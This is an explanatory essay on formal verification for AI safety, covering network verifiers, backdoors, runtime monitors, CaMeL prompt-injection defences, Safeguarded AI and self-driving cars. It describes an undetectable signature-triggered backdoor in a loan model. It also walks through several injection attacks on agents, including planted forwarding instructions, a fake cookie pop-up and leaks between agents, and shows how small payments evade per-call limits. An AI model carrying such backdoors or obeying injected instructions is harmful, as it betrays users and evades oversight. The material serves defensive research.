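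Some researchers use another network in place of the missing definition. In one competition test, a generator draws road scenes containing a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks both networks together, so it can treat the chosen distance as the right answer. The competition's winner proved eight of the test's 21 cases and refuted 12. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can draw, and the generator might draw the vehicle at the wrong distance.

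Proofs about language face the same difficulty. Another test used small classifiers meant to recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is a robot, or is asking for medical advice. A language model turned each sentence and several paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checked that the classifier gave the right answer for every point in a box containing all those lists. The proof doesn't cover a paraphrase that falls outside the box. The classifiers also answer only narrow yes-or-no questions. No one has a formal definition of "answers helpfully", which a proof of helpfulness would need.

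A hand-written pedestrian detector would face the same problem. Its author could prove that it never crashes, but not that it finds every pedestrian. seL4 and an image classifier have different kinds of tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that programs are provable and networks are not. A fairer comparison would use a task with an exact specification, such as addition. Programs do have an advantage on such tasks, because each line has a purpose that an invariant can express, while trained weights come with no such explanation. Sketchpad's certificate got around the missing explanation by limiting the network to 2,446 possible views.

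### Backdoors that efficient tests can't find

Suppose a bank hires a firm to train a network that approves or rejects loans. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues showed how the firm could secretly keep control of the decisions. The network behaves normally unless certain small details of an application, such as the final digits of its figures, form a valid digital signature, in which case it gives whatever answer the firm wants. The firm can slightly alter any application to include a signature, but anyone without its secret key would have to forge one. If secure signatures exist, no efficient tester who can only submit applications will detect the backdoor.

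Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues did this for a restricted kind of network, in which training adjusts only what comes after an initial layer of random weights. The firm draws those random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. If a certain lattice problem is hard, nobody can efficiently distinguish them from ordinary random weights, even with the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a similar construction for simple networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

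This limits verification as well as testing. With such a backdoor, every application can be changed slightly to get a different answer. If the honest version of the network has no such weakness, an efficient verifier that certified every honest version and no backdoored one could tell them apart, which contradicts the theorem. So any efficient verifier that never certifies a vulnerable network must also reject some sound ones.

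The theorem doesn't show that existing models contain backdoors, and nobody has proved the stronger version for large language models. A bank can avoid this attack by training the network itself with its own random numbers. The simpler attack, which uses a signature check, also works in any other program that customers can use but not read. In ordinary source code, though, a reviewer would probably notice the check.

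### Turning weights into explanations

One way to make proofs about a network easier is to extract a program from it. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on simple algorithmic tasks. Their software simplified each network, grouped its internal states into a finite set, searched for formulas that reproduced the changes between states, and wrote the result as Python code. This worked on 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 had failed to program. For binary addition, it recovered the usual method of carrying from one column to the next.

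People can then prove the extracted program correct and run it instead of the network. But extraction helps with this only if people can understand the program. In *Position Paper*, Juliano (2019) argued for machine learning that produces source code directly, but expected the first results to be full of meaningless names and warned that "incomprehensible source code is just another type of opaque model".

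An explanation of how a network works can also shorten a proof about it, without replacing the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and running the model on all of them gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof relies on the fact that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof bounds how much the smaller numbers can interfere, which avoids checking every combination.

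Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Better explanations of the models allowed shorter proofs with tighter bounds, but the shortest proofs guaranteed much lower accuracy than the models actually had. The main obstacle was small leftover errors with no pattern anyone could explain. A proof has to assume the worst case for each error, and these assumptions add up, much as they do with interval bounds.

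Explanations of larger models usually rely on a simpler stand-in network whose internal signals, called features, have labels that people can read. Ladner and Althoff tested whether the features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. In their opening example, replacing one word with a synonym changed the features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, so a safety reviewer who relied on them would have let a dangerous request through. Training the stand-ins for verification reduced the certified gap between one of them and GPT-2 by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in place. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of single-word substitutions.

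In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus away from seeking complete explanations of networks. In a note on the team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that fully describing a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already uses such translations to help people monitor models. But a proof needs an explanation of everything the weights do, including the messy remainder that made the shortest proofs fail in Gross and colleagues' experiment.

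### Proofs written by AI

AI is making it much easier to produce proofs for ordinary software. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, 44% in a version of Rust that supports proofs, and 27% in Lean. The tasks were small, and the models were those of 2025. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou reported that by 2026 AI agents were writing proofs about the machine code of real smart contracts.

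Early in 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean project used Claude to rewrite the zlib compression library in Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This guarantee is valuable, but it again shows the specification gap, because a program that leaves every file unchanged would also meet the specification. Someone still has to measure whether the files get smaller.

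Amazon's cloud division uses both proof and testing for Cedar, its language for access rules. According to Lean's website, engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof covers every input to the model, but the production code is checked against the model only on the inputs tested.

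Progress in mathematics has been even faster. Lean's timeline for January 2026 lists proofs of previously open problems posed by Paul Erdős. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, 85 times as long as the original seL4 proof. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks.

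### Why the checker can be trusted

Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works, no matter who suggested them. Lean applies the same idea to proofs. Its software turns each proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. An AI can use any method to find the steps, including guesswork, because the kernel rejects the proof if any step is wrong.

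Reviewers still have to check a few things themselves. The kernel could contain a bug, so they also run separately written checkers. These checkers matter more when AI writes the proofs, because training that rewards accepted proofs would also reward exploiting a bug. An author could also slip in an extra axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, but Lean can list every axiom a proof uses.

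Most importantly, reviewers have to check that the theorem is the one they care about. For the Riemann hypothesis, this means reading a few lines and the definitions behind them. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already described a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so reviewers had a statement that wasn't written to suit this proof.

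Most network verifiers don't yet offer this kind of assurance. When one reports that a property holds, users have to trust the whole tool. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such answers on record, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require every tool to produce proofs that another program can check. Users could then rely on Vibecheck's results without trusting the code that Claude wrote.

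## Guarantees for systems that contain an unproved network

Engineers can leave a network unproved and put a small piece of classical software between it and the outside world. They then prove that this software blocks every request from the network that would cause a particular kind of harm. A proof checker treats proofs from an untrusted source in much the same way.

### A backup controller that takes over

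Control engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Its best-known form, the Simplex design, dates from the 1990s. An advanced controller, which may be a network, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks each of its commands, and a switch hands control to a simpler, verified backup controller if a command would put the machine in a dangerous state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

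*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) formulates the switching rule as a check one step ahead. If the advanced controller's command would put the machine in a state from which the backup controller can still keep it safe, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise, it uses the backup controller's command.

Suppose a network drives a car towards a stationary obstacle d metres away, and the backup controller simply brakes. The car is moving at speed v, it can accelerate by at most a, and its brakes slow it by at least b. The monitor checks every τ seconds. It lets the network drive for the next τ seconds only if

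vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / (2b) ≤ d

The first two terms add up to the furthest the car could travel before the next check, and the third is its stopping distance after that. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a = 3, b = 5 and a check every tenth of a second, the left side is 43.2 metres. If the obstacle is 50 metres away, the network keeps control. If it is 43 metres away, the brakes override the network and the car stops after 40 metres, 3 metres from the obstacle.

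The proof uses an invariant, like the one for the receipt program, which is that at every check the car can still stop in time. If the network drives, the inequality ensures this stays true at the next check. If the brakes are on, the stopping distance shrinks by exactly as much as the distance to the obstacle. So the car never hits the obstacle, even if the network always asks for full acceleration.

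However, the proof depends on the value of b. On ice, the brakes might slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared. A monitor still set to 5 would brake about 43 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at 15 metres per second. The proof also depends on the measured distance, which in a real car may come from another network.

Engineers could always assume ice, but then the brakes would take over at 105 metres even on a dry road. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off for mobile robots. Its system works out the safe region for the current conditions while the robot is running, and can switch between several backup controllers. It kept the robots safe when the researchers introduced faults, and when the main controller was a network that had learned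 by imitation.

The backup doesn't always need its own proof. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced that proof with checks at run time and proved the whole system safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably never collided.

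A guarantee against collisions doesn't ensure that the car reaches its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most filters that give this guarantee check for immediate dangers. A car can avoid every collision and still use so much of its remaining budget that it can't reach its next checkpoint.

### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

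Reinforcement learning makes safety harder, because a learner has to try actions to learn which ones are bad. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a program called a shield, which can be placed before the learner to give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner to replace only its unsafe actions.

One example in that work is a water tank. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, an open valve adds up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. If the valve opens at 97 litres, the level can reach only 99 after one second but could reach 103 after three. The shield must therefore forbid opening the valve above 94 litres. It finds such limits by using a model of the tank to work backwards from the states it must avoid.

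The shield needs a model of the environment, but not of the learner. Sometimes every action carries some risk, as in the small grid world in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which has a slippery floor next to lava. The designer sets a threshold for how much risk the shield will allow. The software generates the model of the grid automatically, but no one can do that for a city street.

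### Ordinary code around an AI agent

An AI agent that handles email is exposed to prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a message or web page that the agent will read. The agent's language model reads the user's request and the attacker's text in the same context. Training can make the model less likely to obey the attacker but can't guarantee that it won't.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), puts the guarantee in ordinary code. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the agenda, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request and writes a short program:

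```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
send_email(address, agenda)
```

A second, "quarantined" model, which can't call any tools, does the reading in the middle line. An interpreter, which is classical software, runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it.

An attacker might add a line to the notes telling the agent to forward every file to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the notes, so the program it has written contains no such step. A subtler attacker might replace Bob's address with another one, and the program would then run as written and send the agenda to the wrong person. But the interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can block the email or require the user's approval first. Meijer's design also keeps values away from the model and fills them in with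 ordinary software, although his example was about accuracy.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the main guarantee. The user's request and other trusted information determine a plan, and the agent can make only the tool calls in that plan. Untrusted data may affect which branch of the plan runs, but can't add a branch. The guarantee holds whichever models the system uses, but it doesn't cover whether the plan is good or whether the quarantined model reads the notes correctly.

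### What the protection costs

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks and used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent, which completed 84%. CaMeL completed far fewer tasks when *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested an adapted copy of the released version on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival completed 59. The setups differed, so CaMeL's completion rate probably depends heavily on the model and on how well someone has adapted CaMeL to the tools.

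A plan is hard to write before seeing any data. For example, the privileged model has to predict what form each tool's output will take, while an ordinary agent can look at the output first. Planning ahead is even harder for agents that work by viewing a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write a complete branching plan before anything appeared on the screen. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

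It also remained vulnerable to an attack that stays within the plan. Many websites show cookie pop-ups, so a typical plan includes a branch for closing them. An attacker can draw a fake cookie pop-up inside an advertisement, and the agent will click it and land on the attacker's site. The guarantee still holds because the click was in the plan, but it doesn't protect the user from this attack.

### When secure parts make an insecure whole

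Peters-Gill and colleagues found that several CaMeL agents working together can lose the guarantee that each has alone. In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. One agent read the applications from a database, and the coordinator passed a summary to another agent that sent messages. An attacker had put an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent treated the instruction as untrusted data and ignored it. But the coordinator's message to the messaging agent contained the attacker's text. The messaging agent treats everything in such a message as a trusted request, so it emailed the data to the attacker.

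The researchers also proved that this problem arises in any system where a tool returns untrusted data and agents can pass on what they learn from tools. In any such system, some request will let that data change the system's plan. Their remedy sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and keeps the labels on the data as it moves between agents.

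On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the extended version. These are averages over five very different models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks worked on GPT-4.1 and none of 949 worked on GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 result may not mean that better models can do without the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and that in large-scale tests, attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model tested.

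The drop in completed tasks was also smaller with stronger models. On a separate set of industrial tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The extended version reduced the share for those two by less than one additional point.

Engineers usually use contracts to combine the guarantees of separate parts. A contract states what one part guarantees, provided that the other parts meet their own contracts. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) does this for control systems made of several components, with a monitor that checks the contracts while the system runs. In the braking example, the controller is guaranteed to stop in time if the sensor reports the distance correctly and the brakes work as specified.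 Other contracts have to guarantee each of those conditions. In the Slack example, the third agent treated its instructions as coming from a trusted user, but the coordinator didn't guarantee that they did.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this kind of guarantee to much more powerful AI. Their approach gives a system a world model, which describes how its actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee might be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

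The braking monitor is a small example. Its world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on acceleration and braking. Its specification is that the car never hits the obstacle, and the inequality is used to verify this. For a more ambitious system, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the details are uncertain, it should allow for a wider range of outcomes than can really happen, as the monitor does by allowing for full acceleration.

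In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the stronger claim that such systems are "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). They argue that people can't outwit a system much more intelligent than themselves, but even that system can't prove a false theorem or do something mathematically impossible. They propose hardware that will run a program only if the program comes with a proof that it meets the required specification. AI would find the proofs, and simple checkers would confirm them.

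### Can anyone model the physical world?

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people worry about happen in the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which nobody has for a city or a human body.

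Proving that a molecule can't hurt anyone would require a model of everything it might do in the body. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, compared this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. A system limited to verified tools would also struggle to compete with generally capable AI.

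In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be provably safe. He also expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and it has now passed that level. Another participant liked the idea of programs that carry their own proofs but found the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

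Dalrymple and colleagues also offer a partial answer: the world model need not be complete. The braking proof requires only a lower limit on b, not the chemistry of rubber. This answer works well when a machine has a safe action, such as stopping, and a few measurable numbers determine whether that action will work. It helps much less with an AI that designs drugs or advises a government, because nobody knows what the equivalent of braking distance would be. Faster theorem proving doesn't fill that gap, because the missing part is the world model.

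### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aims were to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as power grids and supply chains, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

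In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to train specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that general models now seemed likely to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser.

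Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, says the programme changed because AI advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, is now building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software. One of the designs it still hopes to certify for physical systems is the Simplex design, which has a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

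ARIA's funding has moved from physical systems towards software, where Dickson's objection is weakest, although ARIA doesn't present any of this as a concession to critics like him. Ammann also lists as an open question how far the approach still depends on the AI agents being reliable and well behaved. Proof checkers don't remove that dependence if the agents also write the specifications.

### Two ways to build a self-driving car

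Companies already test these ideas in cars on public roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software uses an end-to-end network. Elon Musk said that version 12, released widely in 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written C++ with a network trained on video of people driving. Waymo and Mobileye also use networks heavily, but keep more explicit structure around them.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, defended the end-to-end design in October 2025. A car might have to choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly using the oncoming lane. It is hard to write down how bad each option is, but human drivers make such choices all the time and a network can learn from them. Elluswamy also argued that separating seeing from planning loses information. A list of detected objects might record both chickens about to cross the road and geese sitting still as "birds", although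 they call for different driving. The same argument favours end-to-end systems in weather forecasting and document reading, and it is just as strong here.

Mobileye argues that some driving rules should be explicit. In 2017, its co-founder Amnon Shashua and two colleagues published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for when a car must brake. The formula for following another car takes the stopping distance from the earlier braking inequality and subtracts the distance the car in front needs to stop. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the one in front can slow by at most 8 metres per second squared, the front car needs at least 25 metres to stop, so a gap of 18.2 metres is enough. The formulas are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, though others may still crash into it. Mobileye also objects that a network trained on human driving learns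 common habits, including wrong ones such as rolling through stop signs.

An explicit rule can also be wrong. In 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a deliberate feature of their software let them roll slowly through some stop signs. The company could remove the feature with an update. If a network had learned this behavior from thousands of videos, engineers would have had to retrain it and then measure whether the behavior was gone.

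Mobileye's other main argument is for redundancy. It has developed one system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Suppose each misses something dangerous once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Testing the systems separately would also be far easier, because by the 3/n rule, 30,000 hours without a failure would support each system's figure, while the combined figure would require 300 million.

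This failure rate assumes that the two systems fail independently. If just 1% of each system's failures also affect the other, perhaps because both networks learned from similar examples, the combined system fails about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as it would with independent failures. If either system can trigger the brakes, the car also brakes for the false alarms of both.

Waymo's design has become somewhat more like Tesla's. In December 2025, Waymo described a large model that it can train end to end but that also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layout. A separate layer checks the routes the model proposes. So the dispute is more about how much information a car should expose for other software to check than about whether networks should drive.

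### What the crash figures can settle

Waymo has the better evidence of safety. In a study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, its researchers compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The study covered a few cities, most of them with mild weather, and was too small to compare deaths. The RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills fewer people per mile than human drivers.

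In November 2025, Tesla reported about five million miles between major collisions when drivers used Full Self-Driving, compared with about 700,000 for the average US driver. These cars had a driver who was supposed to step in, so the figure measures the driver and the network together. The average US car is also older and has fewer safety features. Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat, and withheld most of its crash descriptions from the public version of its reports to the US road safety regulator.

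Both companies have had trouble with traffic laws. In October 2025, the regulator opened an investigation into reports that Teslas using the software had run red lights and broken other rules. Two months later, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school bus rule is simple enough to state in a sentence, but Waymo's cars still broke it despite the software's more structured design.

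We can't tell from the figures which architecture is safer, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and drive in limited areas. Tesla relies on cameras and sells its software to drivers almost everywhere in the country. A fair test would run both designs in the same cars on the same roads, but no company has published such a test.

### Records and permissions

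A tool call has to pass through ordinary software, which can record the call, its inputs and its result, and can refuse it. Work inside a network leaves much less to read. People often rely on the model's written reasoning instead, but that may be getting less useful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If networks take over more of the work that tools do now, inspectors will probably have fewer records.

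How useful a record is depends on the tool. A person can understand a request to pay £400 to a landlord, and software can compare it with a limit. A request to click at a certain point on the screen is much harder to judge because, as Foerster and colleagues point out, the same click could log a user in, delete data or open a malicious site. A steering command is also hard to judge, since three degrees to the left might be a lane change or a mistake.

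Broad permissions are also weak protection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which limits what an agent's software can reach. If the sandbox lets the agent send email, an attacker can still get the agent to send private data in an ordinary-looking message. CaMeL's checks are narrower because they depend on where the message's contents came from.

Checks on individual calls can miss a harmful combination of calls. Suppose software refuses any payment above £500. An agent can still move £9,980 in 20 permitted payments of £499. A daily limit would stop this, but only if someone had thought to set one. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL with rules about whole plans. For example, an agent may not disconnect a computer from the network without approval, and it must resolve or escalate every security incident before it finishes. Before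 the agent calls any tool, a model checker, a program that explores every path through the plan, tests the plan against these rules. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, the agent can use that path to repair the plan. To keep the number of paths finite, the checker includes some that could never happen, so it sometimes blocks a safe plan.

This works for one agent with one plan. If the 20 payments came from 20 agents, each with its own plan and log, every plan would pass, and someone would have to combine the logs to see where the money had gone.
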